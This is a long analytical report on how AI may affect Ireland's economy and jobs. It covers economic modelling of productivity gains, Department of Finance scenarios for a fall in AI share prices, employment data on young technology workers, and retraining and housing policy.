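He used a computable general equilibrium model, which is a set of equations representing every market in an economy. Firms choose the cheapest mix of workers, machines and materials, households spend what they earn, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. That balance is the "general equilibrium", and "computable" means a computer solves the equations using figures for real economies. The economist fits the model to one year's data, changes an input such as productivity, and solves it again. The estimated effect of the change is the difference between the two solutions.

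Modelling every market captures knock-on effects that a model of one industry would leave out. If chemical plants hire more people, for example, those people have to come from somewhere, and other employers have to pay more to keep their staff.

Khabbazan's model has 44 sectors and eight regions: Ireland, the rest of the EU, the United States, Britain, China, India, the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and the rest of the world. In the model, buyers treat Irish products and their foreign equivalents as similar but not identical, so a lower Irish price wins some but not all orders. The baseline year is 2025, but the data on each industry's costs and inputs come from a 2017 database that Khabbazan scaled up to match later growth. Ireland's technology workforce has grown a great deal since 2017, so the model's mix of Irish industries may be somewhat out of date.

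He drew on earlier IMF and OECD research for AI's effect on productivity and ran low, medium and high versions. The gains are larger in knowledge-intensive sectors and richer countries. They also arrive in every region at once, so Irish firms and their foreign competitors improve together.

### Output, prices and incomes

| Change from the 2025 baseline | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (real GDP) | +2.5% | +6.9% | +10.1% |
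| Exports | +2.7% | +7.5% | +11.1% |
| Consumer prices | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.6% |
| Income from labour | +1.4% | +3.7% | +5.2% |
| Income from capital | +2.7% | +7.2% | +10.4% |
| Household consumption | +7.3% | +20.0% | +29.4% |

These are one-off differences between two states of the economy, not yearly growth rates. Khabbazan describes them as medium-to-long-term effects and gives no date. If the gains built up over ten years, the high gains would add about one percentage point a year to growth and the low gains about a quarter of a point.

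Exports grow because production becomes cheaper. Export prices fall by 0.3% in the low scenario and 1.6% in the high one. Sales to every region rise, with increases in the high scenario ranging from 8% for Britain to 14% for Mercosur.

The paper reports total labour income but not wage rates. Because the model has a fixed supply of workers and no unemployment, average pay must rise about as much as total labour income, which rises 5.2% in the high scenario. Prices fall slightly, so the purchasing power of average pay rises by nearly 6%.

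Owners of capital gain twice as much as workers in percentage terms, but the resulting shift from pay to profits is modest, at most about 1.2 percentage points of their combined total. In the IMF researchers' 2024 model of the British economy, the share going to capital rose by 5.5 points.

The figure for household consumption looks odd, since people can't normally spend 29% more when the economy has grown by 10%. The model's assumptions probably explain this. All income earned in Ireland, including the profits of foreign multinationals, is assumed to go to a single Irish household. Government services and construction hardly grow, so nearly all the extra output seems to end up as consumption. Consumption is a small part of Irish GDP, so a gain worth 10% of GDP is a much larger percentage of consumption.

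In reality, a large part of those profits belongs to shareholders abroad, so the consumption result is a poor guide to how much better off Irish people would be. The output and export results are still reasonable estimates of how much more firms in Ireland might produce.

### Why higher productivity can add or remove jobs

Khabbazan gives the change in output and in the number of workers for each sector. Dividing the first by the second gives the change in output per worker. The figures here are for the high scenario. In the low scenario, the same sectors gain workers and the same sectors lose them, but the changes are smaller.

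| Sector | Output | Output per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +30.5% | +9.4% | +19.3% |
| Hotels and restaurants | +20.1% | +4.7% | +14.6% |
| Land transport | +18.4% | +6.3% | +11.4% |
| Wholesale and retail | +19.0% | +10.3% | +7.8% |
| Finance and insurance | +18.1% | +16.0% | +1.8% |
| Telecommunications | +12.6% | +15.0% | −2.1% |
| Health and social work | +6.1% | +8.9% | −2.6% |
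| Construction | +1.2% | +6.6% | −5.1% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +8.8% | +14.7% | −5.2% |
| Public administration and defence | +2.8% | +8.5% | −5.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | +0.4% | +8.1% | −7.1% |
| Machinery | −3.6% | +7.8% | −10.6% |

Output per worker rises by similar amounts in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, yet chemicals gains nearly a fifth more workers and pharmaceuticals loses 7%.

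Suppose the chemical industry starts with 1,000 workers who make 1,000 tonnes a year. If output per worker rises by 9.4% and orders stay the same, the industry needs only 914 workers, and 86 lose their jobs. But each tonne now costs less to make, so firms cut their prices, and buyers, especially foreign ones, order more. Orders rise to 1,305 tonnes. Making that much takes 1,305 ÷ 1.094, or about 1,193 workers, so the industry hires 193 people from other sectors.

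A pharmaceutical industry of the same size could also do its existing work with about 925 of its 1,000 workers. Its orders rise only to 1,004 tonnes, which takes 929 workers, so the other 71 leave.

A sector takes on workers when its sales grow faster than its output per worker, and loses them when sales grow more slowly. Khabbazan attributes the job losses in pharmaceuticals to productivity gains in an industry that relies heavily on capital. That reliance on capital may also be why the industry's sales barely grow. In the model, the return on capital rises twice as fast as pay, which raises costs most for industries that use a lot of capital.

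The same rule explains a result that seems to contradict the exposure scores. Finance is one of the most exposed sectors in Ireland and has the largest rise in output per worker in the table, but it gains a few staff because its exports grow by 16%. Construction has little exposure but loses 5% of its workers because demand for buildings hardly grows. Exposure may be a fair guide to where productivity will rise, but the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy.

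### How far to trust the sector results

The growth in hotels, restaurants and shops probably depends on the implausible rise in consumption. If foreign shareholders kept their share of the profits, Irish households would have less to spend on meals and shopping, and these sectors would need fewer of the workers that other sectors release. The growth in chemicals is more plausible because it comes from exports, but a large percentage gain in a small industry may not add many jobs.

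The list of 44 sectors also has a serious gap, because none is labelled software or computer services. This work accounts for most of Ireland's services exports and is presumably counted under telecommunications or professional services. Both sectors lose workers in the model, but neither result is much of a guide to what would happen to programmers at a multinational in Dublin.

Khabbazan doesn't give the total share of workers who change sector, but it must be fairly small. No sector loses more than 11% of its workers even in the high scenario, and the shrinking sectors that employ many people lose about 5% or less. If half the workforce were in shrinking sectors and those sectors lost 5% of their workers on average, 2.5% of all workers would move, or about 70,000 people.

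That is only the net movement between sectors, and much of the disruption from AI could happen within them. If a bank dismisses 100 clerks and hires 102 data engineers, the model shows only a net gain of two workers, even though 100 clerks need new work and few of them can become data engineers.

### What the model assumes away

Khabbazan acknowledges that the model leaves out unemployment and displacement. Workers move freely between sectors, so when professional services need 5% fewer people, the new solution already has those people working elsewhere. In the model, an accountant in Dublin can become a chemical technician in Cork without retraining, spending time out of work or looking for somewhere to live.

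The model also does not describe how an economy moves from the first solution to the second. It would give identical results for two countries that reached the same final mix of jobs, even if one got there through twenty years of retirements and new graduates and the other through three years of mass redundancies.

The model represents Ireland as a single household, so it does not measure how gains and losses differ between people. The 5.2% rise in labour income could be a rise of about 5% for everyone, or a large rise for some and a fall for others. Khabbazan refers readers to the study by Doorley and colleagues for evidence on this.

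The model could understate the gains because it treats AI as a fixed boost to productivity, so firms don't build up AI equipment or skills over time, and success in one year doesn't lead to more invention in the next. Leaving out the electricity that data centres use makes the gains look larger, though the model does include the extra energy that a larger economy needs. Carbon dioxide emissions rise by about 17% in the high scenario. Khabbazan found that a carbon price high enough to cancel that increase would only slightly reduce the gain in output, from 10.1% to 9.8%.

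### Two opposite limits

In the ESRI study, by contrast, nobody who loses a job finds another. Average household income falls in its central scenario, whereas incomes rise in all of Khabbazan's AI scenarios.

The two models are best read as opposite extremes of how quickly workers adjust, since workers have already finished adjusting in Khabbazan's and haven't started in the ESRI's. The real outcome should lie between the two, closer to the ESRI's in the first months after a wave of redundancies and closer to Khabbazan's after some years, if workers can retrain and move.

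How much unemployment AI causes depends partly on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Suppose AI displaces 20,000 Irish workers a year, which is the ESRI's central figure spread over ten years. If each takes six months to find work, about 10,000 are unemployed at any time, or 0.3% of the labour force. If each takes two years, the number rises to 40,000, or 1.3%.

The ESRI researchers make a similar point about the public finances. According to ThinkBusiness, they think state revenue could rise if job losses are small or workers move quickly to new jobs.

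The limits apply only to the speed of adjustment, not to Irish incomes, because the two studies also assume different gains in productivity and pay. AI could be less useful than in Khabbazan's low scenario, or displace more people than the ESRI assumed.

Although the IMF team warned that AI could affect over 40% of Irish jobs, its main forecast is much closer to smooth adjustment, with no jump in unemployment. The team expects an unemployment rate of 5.0% in 2026 and 5.1% in 2031. It expects employment to grow every year, though the yearly rate slows from 1.2% to 0.8%.

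### If AI disappoints investors

Khabbazan's scenarios all assume that AI makes firms more productive. The IMF team's table of risks includes the opposite possibility, a "disorderly AI correction" in which investors lose faith in those gains. The team also said that growth could exceed its forecast if AI is adopted rapidly and managed well. Irish officials broadly agreed with the team's assessment but considered the medium-term risks more balanced, partly because AI might raise productivity.

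A fall in American share prices would affect Irish workers mainly through their employers. In The Irish Times' *Ireland would suffer most from AI bust* (2025), Conor O'Toole of the ESRI said that a few large technology companies were driving most of the rise in American share prices, and that many of their global operations are in Ireland. A sudden loss of profits at these companies could therefore affect Irish jobs and output.

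On 22 July 2026 the Department of Finance published estimates of the damage a fall in share prices would do. The Currency's *Budget 2027 and the best laid plans* quotes the officials' list of how it would spread: households would be less wealthy, credit would be harder to get, multinationals would invest and employ less, and foreign customers would buy less. Wealthier households would suffer more because they are more likely to own shares.

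The estimates mainly use modified domestic demand, which is spending in Ireland excluding items such as aircraft bought by leasing companies and intellectual property bought by multinationals. Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* gives the results for two scenarios.

In the central scenario, American share prices fall by about 10% and recover gradually. Within a year, Irish domestic demand is 1.6% lower than it would have been. Investment is 4.5% lower, exports 2.6% and household consumption 0.7%. Employment growth over the first year is 0.7 percentage points weaker. In the more severe scenario, share prices fall by 20% and domestic demand by about 3.25%.

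Ireland has about 2.84 million people in work, so 0.7% is roughly 20,000 jobs. Most of these would probably be jobs that employers never created. The IMF team expects employment to grow by 1.1% in 2027, and a loss of this size would reduce that growth to about 0.4%.

The severe scenario would take 3.25 points off growth in domestic demand, which the IMF team forecasts at 2.6% in 2027, leaving a small contraction. If the effect on employment also doubled, the number of people in work would fall slightly.

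### Criticism of the Department's estimates

The Irish Times' *How bad would an AI crash really be for Ireland?* (2026) judged the exercise "limited but useful". A fair criticism is that the scenarios are mild, since American share prices fall by 10% fairly often without any bubble bursting, and they fell by almost half after the dotcom boom. The estimates also roughly double when the fall in share prices doubles. This is reasonable for small falls, but in larger crashes the damage tends to grow faster than the fall itself, because frightened lenders stop lending and firms that would have survived a small fall go bankrupt.

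Debt makes that more likely this time. The Irish Times opinion article *There is little indication we have a plan for what to do* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies would borrow $570 billion in 2026 to build AI infrastructure. The Department acknowledged that this borrowing could amplify a downturn. The article contrasts the Department's caution with a June warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which advises the world's central banks. The bank compared the AI boom with those in canals, railways and dotcom companies, which ended in recessions, and said an AI bust could also threaten financial stability.

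The article mainly criticises officials for issuing repeated warnings while showing little sign of having a plan. This criticism applies more to the government than to the estimates, which still give a useful idea of what a modest fall would cost.

The central scenario may be too mild for Ireland for another reason. According to Reuters, separate research shows that the boom in AI infrastructure has driven much of the recent growth in domestic demand, which rose by 4.9% in 2025. If companies stopped building data centres, Ireland would lose that spending directly, on top of any harm from lower share prices.

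Irish workers could still face automation if the stock market fell. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect AI companies to make, and those profits could disappoint because competition drives down the price of AI. Cheaper AI would give an Irish insurer more reason to automate its claims office, at a time when nearby technology companies had stopped hiring.

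## What has happened to Irish employment so far

Irish employment was still growing in late 2026, and the unemployment rate was close to its historic low. If AI has affected Irish jobs, it has mainly changed who gets hired, most clearly in technology, which employs far fewer people under 30 than it did in early 2023. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused, and official sources disagree about whether the technology sector has shrunk.

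### Total employment

About 2,884,100 people were in work in the third quarter of 2026, 2.1% more than a year earlier, according to the CSO's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 3 2026* (2026). Unemployment was 4.7% in November, according to The Irish Times' *Irish unemployment rate unchanged at 4.7%* (2026).

The year had started badly. The changes here are from the same quarter of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | People in work | Change in employment | Change in unemployment |
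|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,794,500 | +400 | +17,600 |
| Second | about 2,839,000 | +21,000 | +10,100 |
| Third | 2,884,100 | about +59,000 | about −4,800 |

The first-quarter figures came out the week before the IMF's Dublin briefing. In RTÉ's *Increase in unemployment amid drop in tech jobs* (2026), Kate English, chief economist at Deloitte Ireland, called zero growth "incredibly rare" for Ireland outside the pandemic, and said it was too soon to tell whether AI was involved. Conall Mac Coille, Bank of Ireland's chief economist, thought the survey was very noisy, because it showed full-time work growing by 1.5% while part-time work fell by 5%. The next two quarters support him, since jobs lost to AI would be unlikely to come back within six months.

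Total employment can look healthy while some sectors lose jobs. Mac Coille said in The Irish Times' *Numbers working on-site in Ireland return to pre-pandemic levels for first time* (2026) that construction, industry, education and health had grown fastest in 2025. Fox reports that in the second quarter of 2026, employment was up 6% in education but down more than 8% in professional, scientific and technical work.

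### High-risk and low-risk sectors

The Department of Finance has twice looked for signs of AI's effects in these figures. It sorted sectors into high, medium and low risk from AI, then compared how fast employment grew in each group, both for all workers and for those aged 15 to 29. It published the first results on 18 February 2026 in *Economic Insights*, Volume 1. Hrynczuk presented newer results on 26 May. He compared average employment over the four quarters to early 2024 with that over the four quarters to early 2026, which removes seasonal swings and some of the survey's noise.

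| Sector's risk from AI | Employment growth, all ages | Employment growth, ages 15–29 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5% | −4.3% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Low | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Whole economy | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Young workers did slightly better than average in medium-risk and low-risk sectors, and much worse in high-risk ones. A general slump in youth employment would have hurt them in all three groups. The department made the same point about its February results, but its researchers said it may be premature to attribute the changes solely to AI doing the work, Halpin reported for Reuters.

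Hrynczuk's slides call these results "early signals, not final conclusions", and a little more data has already changed them considerably. If AI were holding back employment in proportion to risk, employment should have grown fastest in low-risk sectors and slowest in high-risk ones. The February figures fit that pattern, with growth of about 4% in high-risk sectors, 4.5% in medium-risk ones and 6.25% in low-risk ones. By May, medium-risk sectors had overtaken low-risk ones, and the fall in employment among young workers in high-risk sectors had gone from 1% to 4.3%.

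The department also sorted whole sectors by exposure, although the exposure scores describe occupations. A hospital clerk is counted in the health sector, and a cook in a software company's canteen is counted in technology. Grouping more and less exposed occupations together probably makes any real effect of AI look smaller than it is.

The February figures also imply that nearly all of the fall was in technology. Young people's employment fell by 1% across the high-risk sectors as a whole and by 20% in technology. Unless technology employed fewer than one in twenty of the young people in those sectors, young people's employment in the other high-risk sectors must have risen. If technology employed a quarter of them, for example, employment in the other sectors rose by about 5%, since a quarter of −20% plus three-quarters of 5.3% is about −1%.

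This is some evidence against the view that AI is already pushing young people out of office work in general. The Irish Times (2026) reports that finance also employed fewer people under 30 than two years earlier, so the growth must have come from elsewhere in the group, perhaps professional services. Professional employment fell in the second quarter of 2026, so this may have changed since.

### Young people in technology

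Hrynczuk's slides include a chart that indexes ICT employment by age to 100 in the first quarter of 2023. If the values follow the order of the chart's legend, the index for the first quarter of 2026 was 62.5 for workers aged 15–29, 108.3 for those aged 30–59, 101.3 for those over 60 and 98.4 for the whole sector.

Those numbers are consistent if about 21% of ICT workers were under 30 in early 2023. Out of every 1,000 workers, 210 would have been under 30 and 790 older. Three years later there would be 131 under 30 and about 853 older, for a total of 984. On this measure, total employment in the sector fell by less than 2%, but the number of workers under 30 fell by more than a third.

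The 37.5% drop is nearly twice the 20% the department reported in February, but it covers three years rather than two. The chart also compares single quarters, and the last of them is the quarter with the strange survey results, so I would put more weight on the 20%.

Workers also leave the group by turning 30, so neither figure is a count of people who lost their jobs. If a company's young staff are aged 22 to 29, with equal numbers at each age, those aged 27 to 29 make up three-eighths of the group, or 37.5%. Three years later, they will all be 30 or older. A company that kept all its staff and hired nobody under 30 would show the same fall as the chart, along with a rise in older workers.

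Real companies do hire some young people and lose others, so the match is partly a coincidence. But it shows that a sharp slowdown in hiring is enough to explain the chart without any redundancies, which fits the department's view that firms have adjusted mainly through recruitment. A burst of hiring in 2021 would also lower the later figures, whatever AI did, because many of the people hired at 26 are now 31. Counting how many people under 30 *start* a technology job each year would avoid this problem.

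### Whether the technology sector has shrunk

The Labour Force Survey shows that ICT employment fell by 20,300, or 10.7%, to about 169,200 in the year to the first quarter of 2026. No other sector lost as many jobs. Computer programming and consultancy accounted for 16,200 of the ICT losses, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment in the tech sector falls by over 20,000*.

Payroll records, by contrast, show almost no fall in ICT employment. In April, the number of ICT employees was down only 0.3% on a year earlier, according to the Irish Examiner's *Number of people employed in April reaches over 2.6m* (2026). In June it was down 0.1%, according to the CSO's *Monthly Estimates of Payroll Employees using Administrative Data June 2026* (2026). In a sector of this size, the difference between the two sources is roughly 20,000 jobs.

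The survey interviews a sample of households and scales up their answers, while the payroll figures come from employers' reports to the tax authorities. Bank of Ireland's economists blame sampling error in the survey for the apparent slowdown in job creation. Mac Coille had already objected in February that a 7% fall in ICT employment didn't match other measures. One of those measures, cited in Bank of Ireland's *Economics Weekly February 13th 2026* (2026), comes from IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies. It counted 77,800 ICT jobs at multinationals in 2025, up 0.5%.

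A collapse in work for freelance programmers seems unlikely to explain the gap. The survey includes self-employed people, whom the payroll figures miss, but it found that self-employment rose by 7.3% across the economy.

The new industry classification should not by itself produce a fall. It split the old information and communication sector in two, as the CSO's *Information Note Labour Force Survey Q1 2026 Introduction of Nace Rev. 2.1* explains, but the CSO recalculated the figures back to 2019 on the new basis.

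The payroll figures are probably more accurate for the sector's total, though the CSO also warns that their methods are still under development. The Department of Finance's figures for young workers appear to come from the survey, which can be off by 20,000 for a whole sector and could be proportionately further off for its under-30s. Payroll records broken down by both age and sector would be a much better check.

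Employment figures broken down by age alone show little sign of trouble. In the year to June 2026, the number of employees fell by 0.2% in each of two age groups, 15 to 19 and 35 to 44, and rose in all the others. Total employee numbers rose 2.4% in the year to September, according to the CSO's *Monthly Estimates of Payroll Employees using Administrative Data September 2026* (2026).

### Job advertisements

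Employers increasingly want people who can work with AI. More than 11% of Irish postings on the jobs site Indeed mentioned AI in November 2025, up from 4% two years earlier, The Irish Times reported, citing the department's February paper. The 2025 share was around three times that in the EU or the United States.

PwC's count is much lower, though both are growing quickly. It found that 2.3% of Irish job advertisements required AI skills in 2024, and that such advertisements rose 60% the following year, according to The Irish Times' *Irish job ads requiring AI-related skills jumped 60% last year, PwC says* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because an advertisement can mention AI without requiring any skill in it.

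Growing demand for AI skills has not made up for weaker hiring for other technology skills. *AI hiring demand rises as tech jobs market cools* (Kitson, 2026) reports results from the consultancy Accenture's tracker of demand for six categories of technology skills. In the first half of 2026, demand for AI skills rose by 10.6%, from about 18,000 postings to roughly 20,000. Demand fell in the other five categories, and total demand fell by 7.2%.

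Job advertising has been steadier across the whole economy. A CSO statistician quoted by RTÉ (2026) described the job vacancy rate as stable since 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, says postings have largely returned to normal after their post-pandemic highs. Measurements of the fall in hiring since 2022 therefore start from an unusually good year.

### Entry-level jobs

The most striking recent figure, from October 2026, is a 16% drop in entry-level hiring in "AI-augmented" sectors, found by the Labour Market Pulse survey and reported in The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026). Attributing the drop to AI would require knowing how entry-level hiring changed in other sectors over the same period. If "augmented" means that AI assists workers in those sectors, the drop is also hard to reconcile with the IMF's theory that such jobs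 are safer.

By coincidence, the American finding on workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was also a 16% fall, but that was a fall in the number employed, while the Irish figure is a fall in the number hired. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, of whom 25 leave each year, and normally hires 25 replacements. If it cuts hiring by 16%, it takes on 21 and ends the year with 96 juniors, so its junior employment falls by only 4%.

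Almost half of employers have reduced the number of entry-level and graduate roles, according to a survey by the recruitment site IrishJobs, reported in RTÉ's *Almost half of employers reduce entry and graduate level roles* (2026). IrishJobs' *Ireland’s Job Market 2026* (2026) gives the sample as 502 employers and 987 workers. The survey links the cuts to rising labour costs as well as AI, so it can't show how many would have happened without AI. But nearly half of employers also planned to hire more people in the second half of 2026.

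In The Irish Times' *What effect is AI having on entry-level roles in Ireland?* (2026), recruiters saw graduate hiring tighten but also thought AI was creating a more varied range of first jobs. The new chief executive of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, said that people overstate the number of entry-level jobs lost to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Number of entry-level jobs being lost to AI overstated* (2026). But the same article reports that AI's effect on the hiring of young workers is causing difficulties. In its July outlook, Ibec (2026), the main employers' group, saw signs of a softer labour market but called AI's effect on it unclear.

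The number of experienced people looking for jobs has also risen. Professional jobseekers increased by 51% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to ThinkBusiness' *Irish professionals seeking work surge 51%* (2026). Total unemployment fell over the same period, so many of these jobseekers presumably already have jobs and want new ones.

### Meta, Oracle and the other multinationals

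In the week before the IMF briefing, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs worldwide, with 350 redundancies expected in Ireland. Oracle announced Irish cuts at about the same time. The Irish Examiner also lists worldwide cuts from the previous year of 9,000 jobs at Microsoft, 11,000 at Accenture and 30,000 at Amazon.

The Meta cuts are small in a sector of about 170,000 workers, and they came too late to explain any of the fall in the survey's first-quarter figures. By IDA Ireland's count, the multinationals' technology workforce in Ireland was still growing very slightly up to the end of 2025, so new hiring had offset any earlier redundancies.

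It is hard to tell from a redundancy announcement what part AI played. AI may now do some of the work, or the company may need the money to build data centres, even if AI can't do the jobs being cut. The company may also have hired too many people in 2021 and cite AI because that is less embarrassing to admit. An executive's explanation is weak evidence for any of these, since investors tend to prefer some reasons to others. It would be more informative to know which jobs were cut and whether the company later rehired for them.

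### Other explanations

At least four other things could have reduced young people's employment in technology. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI doing junior work | Fewer juniors in exposed occupations in every sector, with the largest falls at firms that use AI most |
| Too much hiring during the pandemic | Falls mainly at firms that grew fastest in 2020–22, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, ending once staff numbers are back to normal |
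| High interest rates | Falls in construction and other industries that rely on borrowing, then a recovery as rates come down |
| Multinationals cutting costs worldwide | Similar cuts at the same firms' offices abroad, and little change at Irish-owned firms |
| Fewer people entering the field | Unfilled junior vacancies and rising pay for beginners |

The strongest alternative explanation to AI is overhiring. Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the stockbroker Goodbody, told the Irish Examiner that the weakness in technology could reflect a reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. He said the sector still employed a third more people than before Covid. Overhiring is consistent with the fall being concentrated in technology, and the workers hired in the boom have since been turning 30 and leaving the under-30 group. It fits less well with the fall among young people in finance, unless banks overhired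 too.

The two explanations imply different outcomes over the next few years. The effect of the boom should fade, since firms that stopped recruiting in 2023 will eventually need junior staff again. If technology firms grow through 2027 and still hire few graduates, overhiring will no longer be a good explanation.

Interest rates look like a minor cause. The European Central Bank started cutting rates in June 2024, and the department's figures for young workers in high-risk sectors got worse after that. Construction, which depends heavily on borrowing, added 20,500 jobs in the year to the first quarter of 2026. This doesn't completely rule out interest rates, because heavy public spending on housing may have protected builders, and American technology companies are more affected by American rates.

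The effect of worldwide cost cutting is harder to assess because it overlaps with the effects of overhiring and AI. The flat multinational headcount in 2025 suggests that cost cutting had not yet reduced employment in Ireland much, though a company can keep its headcount flat while replacing graduates with experienced staff.

Fewer applicants to Irish colleges are choosing ICT degrees, but the decline is too recent to have reduced the number of graduates looking for work by early 2026. Hrynczuk's slides show that 4,067 applicants put an ICT degree first in 2023 and only 3,265 did so in 2026, a fall of a fifth, while total applications rose by 14%. Someone who applied in 2023 for a four-year degree will graduate in 2027. School-leavers may well have been reacting to news of redundancies. From 2027, the smaller classes will lower the number of young people in technology even if AI has no further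 effect, which will make the statistics harder to interpret.

Immigration could have changed the supply of young workers sooner. Non-Irish nationals made up 41.4% of employees in information and communication in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Total labour force up 19% since 2019 driven by migration*. For example, if high rents led fewer young programmers to move to Dublin, employment would fall without any change in demand. But employers would then be complaining about unfilled junior posts, and the recruiter Morgan McKinley, quoted in The Irish Times, instead reports slowing demand for junior and generalist staff.

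A better test would compare different kinds of junior workers within the same firm. Suppose a company employs junior programmers, whose work AI can do, and junior technicians who install equipment, which AI can't do. If both groups shrink by 20%, the cause is probably something that affects the whole company, such as overhiring or cost cutting. If the programmers shrink by 35% and the technicians by 5%, AI is the much more likely cause. The department's comparison of sectors can't distinguish these cases, because a slump in technology would reduce hiring there even if AI played no part.

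### The dispute over young workers

The American finding is better evidence than anything yet published for Ireland, because it concerns exposed *occupations* and older people in them did not lose work. If overall demand for programming had collapsed, experienced programmers should have lost work too. But a hiring freeze would also affect beginners first, so the finding doesn't completely rule out the other explanations.

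Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the same exposure index as the IMF and found little sign that exposed American workers as a whole were doing worse than others. The two results are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations, a 16% fall in their employment is serious for new graduates but lowers total employment in those occupations by only 1.3%, which is hard to detect in an average.

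Something similar may explain an apparent contradiction at the IMF. In October 2026, Georgieva wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though the nature of work was changing. The same article cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10%. Her statement is fair for total employment, in Ireland and elsewhere, but too sweeping for hiring, and IMF staff's June report on Ireland was less reassuring about young workers.

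The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reports on a conference on the future of work at the start of December. It says the data suggest that young and mature workers have been hit about equally. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that have made the most effective use of AI. The finding of equal impact mainly challenges the view that young workers are hit hardest, rather than the view that AI is affecting jobs. It also conflicts with the Irish figures for technology, where employment of people aged 30 to 59 rose by 12% while employment of the young fell by 20%.

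Irish unemployment figures give the conference's claim some support. The rate for people aged 15 to 24 was 13.2% in the second quarter of 2026, unchanged from a year earlier, while the rate for older people rose, according to the Irish National Organisation of the Unemployed's *Labour Force Survey, Quarter 2 2026* (2026). In October the youth rate was 11.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Irish unemployment remains near historic low of 4.8%* (2026). If AI were keeping large numbers of young people out of work altogether, their rate should have risen faster than everyone else's.

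The number of unemployed young people can look worse than their unemployment rate, because the number rises with the population even if the rate stays the same. McNamara, in *Irish jobs market cooling as firms pull back on hiring*, observed that the number of unemployed under-25s had risen more than in other age groups. He attributed this partly to strong population growth at that age, along with a tougher market for first jobs and possibly AI.

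The rate counts a computer science graduate who works in a café as employed, and it leaves out those who emigrate or stay in college for another degree. More than 80,000 people aged 34 and under were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, over half the national total, according to The Irish Times' *In a booming economy, why do so many under-35s struggle* (2026). Some of them said that shops, restaurants and hotels had turned them down for being overqualified.

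## Preparing Irish workers and public finances for AI

The IMF team's advice on AI takes up only a few lines of the June staff report. It amounts to a short argument:

1. AI could make Irish firms much more productive.
2. Firms will get those gains only if workers keep learning new skills and can move to where the new jobs are.
3. Ireland should therefore help people retrain, make moving easier (including through affordable housing) and encourage innovation, so that firms have a use for the skills.

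The IMF team did not name a training programme, suggest a budget or say which workers should get priority. Khabbazan's model supports the first step, if one accepts its assumptions. The evidence for the other two steps is more mixed, and some of the unfavourable findings come from IMF researchers.

### Whether retraining helps

Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, studied what happens when employers start asking for skills that hardly appeared in job advertisements in the early 2010s, such as cloud computing. About one vacancy in ten in advanced economies now asks for at least one of these new skills. In American local labour markets, a one-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 2.3% rise in average wages and a 1.3% rise in employment. In Germany, the same increase was associated with a 0.9% rise in wages and no significant change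 in employment.

AI skills are an exception, as growing demand for them has not raised total employment in American local labour markets. In occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, employment after five years was 3.6% lower in areas with more demand for AI skills than elsewhere. Learning to use AI may well help an individual clerk, since vacancies that ask for AI skills offer higher pay, but teaching it to every clerk would not necessarily keep them all in work. Jaumotte and colleagues cite French research in which firms that adopted AI hired more people, but they note that those firms may have taken business from competitors that then shrank.

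The German part of the study includes a rough test of retraining, comparing 96 local labour markets between 2019 and 2023. In areas where the fewest workers had been in retraining or apprenticeships, the spread of new skills reduced employment. Areas with more retraining did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

The same test gave a clearer result for trade unions. Where unions covered more workers, the spread of new skills did significantly less harm to employment, and wages rose slightly less. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that unions protected existing jobs, possibly in exchange for smaller pay rises. Unions could use this to argue for a say in how employers introduce AI. However, the American data show no such benefit, and the IMF team doesn't mention unions in its advice on AI for Ireland.

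Evaluations of government training schemes for adults tend to find that participants are less likely to have a job at first, because they are in class instead of applying for work. The gains usually take two or three years to appear. Ireland's pay-related benefit for people who lose their jobs lasts nine months at most, so a clerk who started a year-long course would need some other support to finish it.

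This suggests that courses work best when they lead to jobs that employers are trying to fill, and that offering more courses would do little by itself. It is not a good reason to abandon retraining.

### Housing and the cost of moving

The case for housing is easier to make. If a bank closes an office in Cavan and the nearest similar jobs are in Dublin, a redundant clerk can take one only if the pay covers Dublin rents. Jaumotte and colleagues found that American areas with stricter land-use rules had smaller wage and employment gains from new skills. They caution that these areas may differ in other ways, so their method does not isolate the effect of the rules.

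The IMF team calls the housing shortage a key bottleneck for firms that want to attract staff and expand. The government plans to deliver 300,000 homes between 2025 and 2030, or 50,000 a year. The team thinks this will take faster planning decisions, denser building and more trained construction workers, and it recommends removing rent controls.

Rent controls give tenants a reason not to move. Rules that took effect in March 2026 let landlords reset rents to market levels in certain situations, so a new tenancy may cost far more. But removing controls would raise the rent of some people who had just lost their jobs. The IMF team accepts that vulnerable households would need continued support.

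Many of the workers most exposed to AI already live in Dublin, where the jobs are, so moving isn't their main housing problem. In its discussion of household debt, the IMF team also says that high earners, especially those at multinationals, may struggle to repay their loans if AI disrupts their work.

### Preparedness and the skill readiness index

A country can be highly exposed to AI without being well prepared to adjust to it. Luxembourg is among the most exposed countries in Europe, but Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that its share of young people graduating with new skills is about a fifth of Ireland's.

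The IMF's older AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. In January 2026, Jaumotte and colleagues added a Skill Readiness Index for 24 countries, which assesses only people.

| Component | What it counts |
|---|---|
| New IT skills | Recent graduates likely to have them |
| New non-IT skills | Recent graduates likely to have them |
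| Adult skills | Scores in international tests of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving |
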